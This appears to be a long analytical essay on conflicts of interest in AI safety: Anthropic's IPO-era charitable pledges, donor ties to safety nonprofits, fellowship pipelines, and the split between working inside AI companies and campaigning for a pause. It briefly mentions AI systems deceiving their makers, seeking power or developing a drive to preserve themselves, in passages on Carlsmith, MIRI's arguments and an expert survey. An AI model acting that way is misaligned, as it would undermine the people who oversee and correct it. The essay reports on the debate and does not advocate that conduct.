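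For comparison, Pollard reports that Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion to all causes since 2014. On this figure, Transformer's claim in March that the pledges were nearly ten times Coefficient's lifetime giving looks too high, and five times would have been closer. Each $1 rise in Anthropic's share price now adds about $1.35 billion to the value of the pledges, more than Coefficient was expected to spend on AI safety in all of 2026. When the stock fell from $97.17 to $88.91 on its second day of trading, the pledges lost about $11 billion in value.

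Most of this money may go to causes other than AI safety. The founders haven't chosen recipients, and in explaining the pledge, Dario Amodei has written more about inequality than about funding safety research. But if they gave a tenth of $112 billion to AI safety over ten years, they would give $1.1 billion a year, enough to match Coefficient.

### Which promises are binding

The founders' pledges are the largest of Anthropic's charitable commitments and the least secure. The company calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its filing. A founder could legally back out, though doing so would break a public promise. The same is true of the Giving What We Can pledge, which Transformer says Dario Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark have signed.

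Dario Amodei has already put 4.6 million shares, a little over 2% of what he has promised, into donor-advised funds. These are accounts run by a charity, where the donor recommends grants but no longer owns what is in the account. He can't take the shares back, though he still votes them under an agreement with the funds. Money can stay in such a fund for years, because US law doesn't require it to pay out a minimum each year.

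Employees have a strong incentive to commit their shares formally, because Anthropic matches what they pledge. Canelakes reports that about half the staff take part, and that the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each one pledged by newer staff, so a long-serving employee's $5 million pledge brings charities $20 million. One participant has said that the commitment is legally binding and that the match covers up to half of an early employee's shares and a quarter of a later one's. TechCrunch, whose estimates Canelakes uses, put staff pledges at $23 billion and the match at $53 billion, at a share price of $95. These figures imply that about two-thirds of the pledged value came from people entitled to the higher rate.

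Anthropic pays the match in a class of its own shares with almost no voting rights, so the match also loses value if the share price falls. Other shareholders bear the cost. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company had shown prospective investors a large non-cash expense for the match.

Anthropic has also set up a Public Benefit Fund and put 846.8 million shares into it, 5% of the total. Its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline, which TechCrunch reports is the IPO price. If so, the first increase would come at about $124.50 a share. Anthropic has already transferred the original shares, but to an entity it wholly owns, and it hasn't announced when the fund will start to pay out.

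| Commitment | Value at $83 a share, $ billion | Legal position |
|---|---:|---|
| Dario Amodei's donor-advised funds | 0.4 | Given away for good |
| Staff pledges | 20 | Binding, by one participant's account |
| Company match | 46 | Set by the terms of the staff plan |
| Public Benefit Fund | 70 | Shares moved to an entity that Anthropic owns |
| Founders' pledges | 112 | Not binding |

Little of this money can reach charities before spring 2027. Most staff can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares for up to 180 days after the IPO, and the founders must hold some of theirs for up to a year. The donations should be safer for charities than FTX's grants were. The charity director Jeff Kaufman pointed out to Transformer that nobody could claw back donations already made if Anthropic's value collapsed, because the donors earned their shares legitimately.

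Giving away most of their shares wouldn't end the founders' control of the company. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that one special share, held by a company belonging to the seven founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. According to Sataua, a founder has a say in how that vote is cast as long as they keep at least 2% of the ordinary shares they had at the IPO. A founder could therefore give away 98% of those shares and still help run the business whose success determines how much the charities receive.

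### Who takes the money

Safety nonprofits have very different rules about such donations. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It said it was usually stricter in practice and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI does accept money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, the research group FAR AI and MIRI had published no policy on gifts from AI company employees when Transformer looked. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses donations from frontier AI companies and, for now, from their employees.

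Tarbell's rule is the strictest on paper, since METR's stated policy would still let it accept a donation from an ordinary Anthropic engineer. But a rule about direct gifts is easy to bypass unintentionally. The same engineer could give to a grantmaker's fund, which could then support METR or Tarbell. Transformer's money comes mainly from Coefficient, whose main donors owned part of Anthropic until 2025. A nonprofit that wanted to avoid such ties would have to ask its funders where their money came from, and might then have very few funders left.

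The question became more pressing in February 2026, when Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling the risks of new models. The policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the revision, acknowledged that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits best placed to review it. A nonprofit that relied on those donations might meet the requirement on paper because it owned no Anthropic shares, even though its budget depended on the share price.

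Anthropic sets a stricter standard for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of its seven directors. Anthropic says the trustees hold no equity in the company and don't share in its profits. If the people who appoint the board should be independent of the share price, those who check the company's safety claims arguably should be just as independent.

### How a shareholding could bend judgement

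The usual complaint is that people who own a stake in Anthropic, or who hope for donations from those who do, will criticise Anthropic too gently and its rivals too harshly. They might also favour rules that Anthropic can easily meet. None of this requires dishonesty. Someone who joined Anthropic because it seemed the most careful of the leading companies will naturally see its mistakes in the best light, even without owning shares.

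Donations could have a similar effect through many separate choices, without anyone planning it. An Anthropic employee who wants to reduce the risks of AI will probably give to research that the company can use, or to the kind of testing that its policies call for. A group that wants Anthropic to stop building frontier models will seem less useful. Transformer expects PauseAI and MIRI to get little of the money for this reason, though it also expects little to reach groups that lobby for faster development. If thousands of employees choose this way, the groups most willing to work with Anthropic will grow fastest.

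A single nonprofit has a fairly weak incentive to protect the share price of its donors' company. Suppose a group gets $10 million a year from Anthropic's staff, who always give away the same fraction of their wealth. Even if its criticism cut the share price by 10%, the group would lose only $1 million a year. It could lose all $10 million if the criticism offended the donors. The group therefore has much more reason to worry about the donors' goodwill than about the share price, and it may hold back criticism even if the donors would not have minded.

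Even if the money biases nobody's judgement, outsiders have a reason to be suspicious. A legislator who hears safety groups propose a rule that would hurt OpenAI more than Anthropic can't easily check their motives. One commenter quoted by Transformer warned that critics could portray groups that take the money as "a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders". Anthropic's own political donations make that case easier to argue.

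Accelerationists have a plainer version of the same conflict of interest. Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Mistral. Strict rules could make those investments less valuable, so the firm's opposition to such rules deserves the same suspicion. But unlike many safety groups, the firm doesn't claim to be an independent judge of whether AI companies are safe.

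Some Anthropic employees reply that owning shares has little effect on them. One, who has pledged to donate half their shares, argues that colleagues will give far more to the same causes anyway, so their own holding adds almost nothing to their existing reasons for wanting the company to succeed. This answers the charge of personal greed well, but it makes the wider problem look worse, because if the argument is right, anyone who cares about those causes has a reason to want Anthropic to prosper, even if they own no shares.

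The same employee thinks friends and colleagues distort people's judgement far more than equity does, which seems likely. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president. If these ties matter most, selling shares or refusing money will fix only part of the problem. A policy can at least require people to get rid of their shares, though, while nobody can ask them to give up their friends.

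Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who has been a harsh critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that he trusted Anthropic's staff to keep most of their promises and would be glad to see them spend the money on improving their own industry, since they know it well. But he thinks paying one's own overseers will work badly unless the whole industry has to answer to someone. On that view, the remedy is public regulation or public money for testing, and where a nonprofit's donations come from matters less once a government can check the same claims.

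### Holly Elmore's charge and the evidence

Holly Elmore makes the most specific accusation of bias, saying that Coefficient won't fund PauseAI US "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient did have connections to Anthropic that could bias it, since Moskovitz and Tuna held shares in the company and Karnofsky moved there.

The refusal alone doesn't show that these connections caused it. PauseAI wants every company to stop frontier development, and a funder that thought a pause unwise, or thought street protests would hurt its own reputation, would also have turned it down. Elmore's explanation must also fit the timing. If Moskovitz's shares were the reason, Coefficient should have become more willing to fund PauseAI once he had given them up. If it didn't, the cause may be loyalty to old colleagues or a sincere disagreement about strategy, and it is very difficult for outsiders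 to tell which.

A funder could get better evidence by giving the same applications to two sets of evaluators, one with ties to Anthropic and one without, and checking whether the first set marked down the company's critics. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already collects separate judgements from each evaluator, so it could do this with little extra work. Researchers could also compare what safety groups said when Anthropic weakened a commitment with what they said when OpenAI did something similar, and check whether groups with Anthropic-linked donors were more lenient. There will be a natural test in spring 2027, when many employees will be free to give for the first time. If their money is influencing the field, groups that call for binding limits on AI companies should start to grow more slowly than the rest. Even that result wouldn't be conclusive, since donors may have honest doubts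 about those groups.

Nobody appears to have run any of these tests. The best reason to expect an effect comes from medicine, where Cochrane reviewers found that drug studies paid for by the manufacturer reach favourable conclusions more often than other studies. The parallel is imperfect because a drug company pays for research on its own product, while Anthropic's employees will be giving as individuals to groups that mostly study AI in general. It is closest for the nonprofits that evaluate Anthropic's models.

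Tallinn's record counts against the simplest form of the charge. In 2023, two years after he invested in Anthropic, he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking all AI companies to pause their largest experiments for six months. In 2025 his fund recommended a grant to MIRI, which wants frontier development halted everywhere. A donor set on protecting his investment would have done neither. But Tallinn is one person, and he had been giving to AI safety for years before Anthropic existed, so he may be a poor guide to what several thousand newly rich employees will do.

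Open criticism of Anthropic hasn't disappeared either. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter is popular in the AI safety community, went through the company's filing line by line in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) and complained that it was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" in order to sound like a normal business. He added that the founders and employees together could overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which he thought looked more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. But a newsletter writer doesn't rely on grants from Anthropic's staff, so if anyone is keeping quiet to protect their funding, it is more likely to be a nonprofit with salaries to pay.

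## How careers and reputation shape what people say

A critic with no grant to lose may care more about the good opinion of friends, colleagues and readers than about money. In a field as small as AI safety, a good reputation also makes it easier to get a mentor, a reference, a job or an invitation to speak. Anyone who wants a career there has reasons to be careful what they say long before a donor has heard of them.

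### From student group to government

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes the route into the field through an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows forum debates about how to do the most good, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. Most people need more steps. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for* recommends taking an introductory course, then applying to the paid fellowships "just to check you can't get in directly". The commenter advises those who are rejected to try an unpaid programme such as AI Safety Camp and then reapply for the fellowships.

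Student groups usually take anyone interested, but the paid fellowships reject most applicants. About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 cohort of MATS, a Berkeley-based training programme. MATS used a language model to remove those who clearly fell short, then to score the rest and cut them to about 600. Mentors ranked the applicants who had chosen them, and about 120 people received offers.

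MATS's scoring favours applicants who have already worked on problems similar to the mentors'. In the main technical track, research skills make up 50% of the score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS multiplies the research part by 0.6 if the applicant's experience is distant from the mentors' work, so an otherwise perfect applicant from a distant field would score 80 out of 100. The formula doesn't measure opinions about AI risk, but people who already worry about it are more likely to have the right experience.

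Mentors have the most influence over who gets into MATS, and according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* they come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as from nonprofits and the UK government. Company staff therefore help choose some of the people who may later judge their companies from outside. When MATS surveyed 123 former fellows in 2025, 32 credited the programme with improving their research skills, 30 with strengthening their résumés, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. MATS concluded that connections and credentials had mattered more than skills, which is true only if one adds the last three answers together. Successful alumni were also probably more likely to reply.

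In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people who had attended one of nine AI safety fellowships and found that 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship. Only 12.4% had done one beforehand, so the programmes bring in newcomers. Clay estimated, very roughly, that 80% still worked in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits, and that about 30 people had taken jobs at frontier companies outside the safety teams.

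Nonprofits often hire people they know. Alex Altair, who was choosing members for a small research team, told Transformer for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that vetting a stranger from the internet took much more work than messaging an acquaintance. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.) METR, which began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, has hired from AI companies, Coefficient and 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers service. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center after working at OpenAI, and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. People who move between these jobs will meet many of the same people at each stage, so they have good reason not to make enemies of them.

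### Which opinions help or hurt

Whether an opinion helps or harms a career can depend on where a person works. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers about the possibility that AI systems will design better AI systems at an ever faster pace. Staff at the frontier companies discussed the idea regularly, with their leaders' encouragement, but raising it at universities was professionally risky. One PhD student said that people who did so might seem "a bit of a crackpot", and a professor described a culture in which people assume that anyone who isn't criticising doesn't know enough.

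Part of this difference comes from people changing employers. Several interviewees said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies, which makes both places more uniform. Sceptics added that the companies answer to investors and have a motive to exaggerate. A former company researcher gave a better reason for the insiders' confidence, saying they had watched earlier objections to rapid progress turn out to be false. The study can't show how common these views are, because only 25 of the 182 researchers invited agreed to take part, and ten of the 25 came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. MATS paid for the research.

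University researchers and the AI safety community are suspicious of each other. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' old distrust of the safety community to their distrust of "someone who’s trying to recruit you to their religion". One person interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) thought the safety community was probably prejudiced against academic work. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and the moderators say a job in alignment isn't enough.

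At the companies, formal review adds to the social pressure. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering. Researchers sometimes never began a project because they expected a refusal. Another former OpenAI researcher said claims about how good AI would be faced a much lower bar than discussion of its downsides.

Opinions that colleagues like can also be unpopular with officials. The journalist Jasmine Sun told Qureshi about a man who thought superintelligent AIs would deserve the future more than humans. Sun doubted that many people at the AI companies agreed, but thought such views made it much harder to pass policy.

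Ahmed and colleagues argue that effective altruists, longtermists and students of existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine the community's forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. Forums and career advisers bring in people who then produce the forecasts and papers that the next recruits read. Members take these ideas into companies, universities and policy groups.

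This fits the career path well. But Ahmed and colleagues study only one community in depth, so they can't show that it is more closed than others. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the journal issue that included Ahmed and colleagues' paper, made a similar charge against mainstream computer science. In their introduction, quoted in Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), they wrote that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seemed to limit what computer scientists could publish.

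### How experts' views divide

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured how far AI safety and AI ethics have separated, using the co-authorship of 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the two. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keyword, and 51% of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both fields, so the division is less clean than these figures suggest. Co-authorship also can't show whether people avoid each other or work on different problems.

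Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. Experts in one cluster see AI as a tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, while those in the other see advanced AI as more like an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Asked whether people overstate catastrophic risks, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. Yet 77% of all respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about such risks.

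The least worried experts also knew least about safety research. About 63% of the sample had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that staying switched on and gaining resources would help AI systems achieve very different goals. Field concludes that safety advocates should explain their basic concepts better. That may help, but perhaps people read about safety because they are already worried. Only a tenth of those Field contacted replied, and most of the roughly ten safety researchers came from a single fellowship.

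Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, rather than in their values. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

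Nobody can check most of these forecasts yet, so people have to decide whose judgement to trust, and they often trust those they know and admire. This would explain how two groups of well-informed people can look at the same systems for years without coming much closer to agreement. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about this, since they analysed only what guests said in public.

### A donor's own reputation

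Donors care about their standing too. In 2024 Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, decided to stop funding several small causes that together made up less than 5% of its grants. They included work on wild animals, on farmed shrimp and insects, and on whether digital minds deserve moral concern. Good Ventures said in its announcement that its leaders were stretched too thin and wanted to concentrate on work they felt more "bought in" to, and it did not mention reputation.

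In the forum discussion of *An update from Good Ventures*, Moskovitz also wrote that some grants harmed the effective altruist brand, "not just us personally", then withdrew part of the comment because readers had misunderstood it. He thought "PR risk" was too narrow a description, because grants also used up his energy, attention and political influence, which were scarcer than his money. Although he couldn't know every grantee, he said he couldn't separate himself from responsibility for them, "reputationally or otherwise".

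Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, lost access to this money and was the decision's most persistent critic. He saw it as closer to a blacklist of methods, associations and conclusions than to a shorter list of priorities. He feared that researchers would learn to avoid any argument that might lead to an embarrassing conclusion. Moskovitz didn't work from Open Philanthropy's office and trusted Habryka's account of how its staff felt. He accepted that his decisions had had an unintended "chilling effect". Another commenter pointed out that most of the bad press was about FTX and AI risk, and Good Ventures was going to keep funding work on AI risk.

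Rethink Priorities, a research group, lost its main support for work on invertebrates and wild animals because of the withdrawal, according to its account in the forum discussion *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*. Another donor agreed to sustain the insect research through 2026. In October 2025 Good Ventures partly reversed its position, becoming willing to fund work on digital minds again and to consider more right-of-centre groups working on AI policy.

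I think reputation was part of the reason, but Moskovitz's own words don't support the simpler story that he was protecting his image.

He wrote at least as much about being tired and about disagreeing with what some grantees did. The distinction hardly matters to a researcher seeking funds, because either way it is safest to avoid subjects that the largest donor finds awkward to defend.

### Leaving the label behind

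After FTX collapsed in November 2022, many people long involved in effective altruism began calling themselves "EA-adjacent" or avoiding the subject. The best-known case came in March 2025, when Wired asked Anthropic's leaders about their links to the movement. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said she was "not the expert on effective altruism", didn't identify with the terminology and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that the movement wasn't a theme of the organisation.

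Forum users quickly listed the ties between Anthropic and effective altruism. They pointed to Daniela Amodei's marriage to Karnofsky and to the couple's 2017 wedding website, which said they were both excited about effective altruism. Her brother Dario was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog and had shared a house with both Christiano and Karnofsky. Askell was the 67th signatory and had been married to William MacAskill, a founder of the movement. At the time, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust included the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

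Given these ties, Daniela Amodei's claim to know little about effective altruism is hard to believe, though they don't show that she still considered herself an effective altruist. An Anthropic employee who does identify with the movement called the quotations misleading, but noted that reporters look for the most damaging remark and that some of Anthropic's strongest opponents are effective altruists too. Other forum users thought it unkind to quote a wedding website. Someone who had recruited for effective altruist organisations said candidates had turned down leadership jobs because they didn't want forum users picking over their private lives. The label can therefore bring unwelcome attention from inside the movement as well as outside.

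People also had reasons other than fear of association with FTX to stop calling themselves effective altruists. A commenter on *EA Adjacency as FTX trauma* suggested that some felt betrayed by the movement's leaders and that others were no longer sure what the name meant. Some people never gave up the name. Nanda wrote in *Neel Nanda's quick takes* that he still identified as an effective altruist, "not EA adjacent".

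The forum essay "The soul of EA is in trouble" objects to the change on moral grounds. It argues that effective altruists once chose AI safety by comparing it with other causes, such as malaria and factory farming, but that many now treat it as the goal itself. It also argues that organisations tone down their concerns to attract talented staff and gain influence, planning to use that influence later for what they really care about, which they may have forgotten by then. One reply argues that people gain respect among effective altruists by working to prevent extinction, but gain it in other ways in Washington, and that their aims may shift to match. The essay accepts that a narrow label can hinder useful alliances, and its author didn't think the movement had reached a crisis.

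### Approval among accelerationists

Accelerationists have no comparable series of courses and fellowships, but they also depend on other people's approval. Founders need investors, and a founder hoping for money from Andreessen Horowitz has little to gain by calling for a pause. A start-up founder interviewed by Field and colleagues said AI companies had to raise perhaps $20 billion a year, and that the key to this was managing investors' expectations.

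Anyone could join e/acc by posting in support of it online, and a member's standing depended largely on having an audience. That probably rewarded confidence and mockery more than careful qualification. Safety researchers face similar pressure. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety group FAR.AI, told Transformer that influence in machine learning increasingly depended on "how many Twitter likes you get".

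Access to officials also affects what people say. With David Sacks advising President Trump, people who wanted a hearing at the White House had reason to talk about growth and competition and keep any fears about extinction to themselves. Supporters of e/acc used the label less as they joined the wider Tech Right, much as people who had called themselves effective altruists came to say they worked on AI safety. Both names had helped people find one another, but became less useful once they wanted influence outside the group.

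Income and approval are harder to separate as motives among accelerationists. Many work for, or invest in, companies that would gain from lighter rules, so the opinions their friends approve of are often also in their financial interest. A safety researcher at a nonprofit could usually earn far more at an AI company, so staying is some evidence of sincerity, though not of being right.

### Does money change minds?

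People's positions on AI tend to match those of their funders and friends. Money may change people's views, funders may seek out people who already agree with them, or like-minded people may find one another first and share jobs and grants later. All three explanations can be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

| Observation | Money changes views | Views attract money | Like-minded people select one another |
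|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions before the first grant | Often differ from the funder's | Already match | Already match |
| Opinions after the grant ends | Drift away from the funder's | Stay the same | Stay the same while friendships last |
| Two applicants with equal merit and the same views, one with friends at the funder | No prediction | Equal chances | The one with friends does better |

There is good evidence that like-minded people gather. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people at an event at Harvard. Before it began, 57% put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 40% or more. In a much larger survey of AI researchers that Field cites, only about 40% put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. The event raised the audience's average estimate from 50.5% to 56.9%. The surveys asked different questions of different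 people, but the audience's views seem to have differed from the researchers' by much more than the event changed them. Years among worried colleagues could change people's views more than one evening does.

Funders choose people partly for their views, since a foundation that wants to prevent AI catastrophe will look for applicants who think one is possible. Grantees can also influence donors. Karnofsky criticised Yudkowsky's institute in 2012, years before Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority.

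The evidence that money changes individual minds is weaker. Good Ventures' withdrawal offers a partial test, because researchers on invertebrates lost their funding although the arguments hadn't changed. Rethink Priorities looked for other donors rather than concluding that shrimp don't matter. But if no other donor had come forward, its researchers would have had to work on something else, so money can change which opinions have full-time advocates even if nobody changes their mind.

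MATS could run a better test by using records it already has to compare applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one, and following what both groups say about AI companies over the next few years. The two groups should start out much alike, so a lasting difference would suggest that the fellowship had changed people. To separate the effect of the money from that of the mentors, friends and job offers, a funder could give some of those who narrowly missed a place the same stipend without the programme. For accelerationists, researchers could check how founders' public statements changed after they took money from a firm that campaigns against AI rules, and compare this with changes among similar founders who raised money elsewhere.

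## The dispute within AI safety over working with AI companies

People who agree that advanced AI could kill everyone have reached opposite conclusions about how to treat the companies building it. Some take jobs there, test the companies' models or help officials write rules. Others want frontier development stopped and try to raise enough public opposition to stop it. Working through companies and officials, often called the "inside game", dominated the field for most of its history, and Coefficient Giving paid for much of it. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* cites a 2025 report in which Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, found most advocacy on AI slow, expert-driven and cut off from the public. (Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder.)

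### The case for working inside

People who argue for joining an AI company believe that frontier AI will arrive whether or not cautious people help to build it. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, they argue, its rivals would hire its engineers and take over its customers. On this view, cautious people can't stop the race by staying out, but by joining they can make sure that at least one leading company shares their worries.

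Such a company can study its own most capable models, which matters because some dangerous behaviour may appear only in models that universities and nonprofits can't afford to train. It can also set an example for other companies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies in December 2023 and May 2024. Governments were also asking for such policies at the time, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence.

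Officials also listen to a successful company more than they would to most nonprofits. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique on LessWrong, accepts that commercial success is "extremely useful for policy influence" and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. These concessions are more credible because CA23 thinks the overall strategy is deeply flawed.

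Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic while still very worried about AI. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he wrote about AI systems that seek power or deceive their makers. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he would help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. He put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's future in double digits and didn't think Anthropic was immune to competitive pressure, but he thought working there might be the best way for him to help. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave, though he recognised that his shares might bias him. One reader asked why someone whose work might lead him to judge a model unsafe should take shares at all.

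*Anthropic are the Good Guys* (Vendrov, 2026), a former employee's account, compares the company's outlook to that of the Los Alamos physicists after the first atomic test. Either side of the dispute can use the comparison, because many of those physicists joined for fear that Germany would build the bomb first, but nearly all kept working after Germany surrendered.

### The case for opposing the companies

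MIRI's staff deny that a careful company could build superintelligence much more safely than a careless one. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI will keep improving after it matches people, and that an AI far more capable than people would be lethally dangerous because it would very probably pursue goals of its own, and very probably the wrong ones. It concludes that if anyone builds such a system with methods like today's, "the expected outcome is human extinction", and that only an aggressive policy response can prevent this.

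Opponents also think a careful company speeds up the race, because another strong competitor leaves everyone less time to test models before releasing them. A careful company also needs a lead to slow down safely. CA23 describes Anthropic's plan as racing to the most capable AI it can control and then pausing to spend its lead on alignment research, but expects that lead to be less than a month. With a lead that short, Anthropic could pause for only a few weeks before a rival caught up, unless its rivals also stopped.

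The opponents think hiring does further damage. A worried researcher who joins a company acquires shares, loyal colleagues and a duty of confidentiality, and the public loses a potential critic. The company can also point to its safety staff when officials ask whether it is being careful, which critics call "safetywashing". Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work on environmental policy, told Transformer that climate campaigners had learned from companies like Exxon not to trust industry. He thought people in AI safety were wrong to sort frontier companies into "good guys" and "bad guys". Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, said in an expert survey quoted in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might think something was going wrong.

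Nate Soares, MIRI's president, is less certain about the ethics. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, written as So8res (2026), he says he doesn't know whether it is right to build something that threatens everyone because a competitor would do it less safely. But he thinks anyone who takes on that responsibility must do everything possible to change those circumstances. He complains that when a television interviewer asked Dario Amodei in September 2026 whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject to the concerns of Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned. Amodei did call for a slowdown that month, which is at least part of what Soares wants.

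Some made-up numbers show why the two sides disagree. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company builds superhuman AI first and 15% if a careful one does, and that a careful company has a 40% chance of winning if it joins the race. By joining, it cuts the overall risk from 20% to 18%. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry, and that adds more than 2 percentage points to the risk, the careful company has done harm. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky might put the two risks at 95% and 94%. Joining then cuts the risk by only 0.4 points, and even slight haste outweighs that.

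The choice of strategy therefore depends heavily on how hard alignment is. Mowshowitz (2026) largely agrees in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He thinks Anthropic is great if the problems are difficult but its methods can handle them. If the problems are well beyond those methods, he thinks "things look rather grim for everyone".

### Mechanize

Some researchers who had received funding from safety donors decided that AI development should go faster. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett all worked at Epoch AI, a research group that Coefficient funds. In April 2025 they launched Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. It builds simulated workplaces where AI agents attempt tasks such as writing software and receive a score for the result. AI companies use the scores to train their models.

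Many in the AI safety community were furious. They had thought of Epoch as a neutral source of forecasts that would help the world prepare. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said the launch looked like confirmation that Epoch's research had been feeding frontier development. Epoch had already lost some trust a few months earlier, when mathematicians who had written problems for its FrontierMath test learned that OpenAI had paid for it.

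Barnett still considered himself an effective altruist and didn't think he had abandoned his principles. He had argued on the movement's forum that faster AI progress could bring medical advances in time to save people alive today, including members of his own family. He also cared about safety, but doubted that delay would clearly improve it. He thought slowing AI had become a "sacred" cause that united effective altruists more than their other values did.

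Opponents of the inside strategy can cite Mechanize as evidence that people who work near the industry come to think like it. But its founders argued openly for their position, and someone who counts the deaths caused by delay can reach it without any influence from an AI company. The episode is awkward for donors, who can pay for people to become experts on AI but can't control what those experts do next. It is also awkward for Anthropic, because TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that the company was working with Mechanize. Coefficient continued to fund Epoch.

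### Protests, a book and an attack

PauseAI, the best-known group campaigning for a halt, began in the Netherlands in 2023 and has branches in the United States and Britain. It forbids its members to break the law. Its protests are often very small, and Holly Elmore, who runs the US branch, has said that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

In September 2025 a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike. One, Michaël Trazzi, fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. A short PauseAI protest had frustrated him, and he told Transformer that protesters had to come every day and be "actually annoying" to put pressure on a company. He later organised Stop the AI Race, a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026, which drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.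 The protesters wanted the heads of AI companies to commit to a pause if all the others did too. A company would give up little by making this promise unless its rivals also made it, so a refusal would be hard to justify.

Soares spoke at that protest, though MIRI had for decades treated mass persuasion as a distraction. In September 2025 he and Yudkowsky had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller for general readers, and he was still touring to promote it the following spring. In February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices. A few weeks later Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez released a bill for a moratorium on data centres. Sanders had already called for one in December 2025, so the meeting can't have given him the idea. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* explains that the rise of AI populism was not going quite as safety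 advocates had hoped.

Warnings about superintelligence have backfired before. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014, helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, fears that a popular movement would backfire in another way, by dropping extinction in favour of more popular causes, such as opposing data centres, and damaging the field's reputation for expertise. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate anyway, and that its laws will reflect whichever groups have organised. Both can cite a 2025 poll by Seismic in which every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. A mass movement would probably care more about other things, as Leicht fears, but a campaign about extinction alone would probably stay small.

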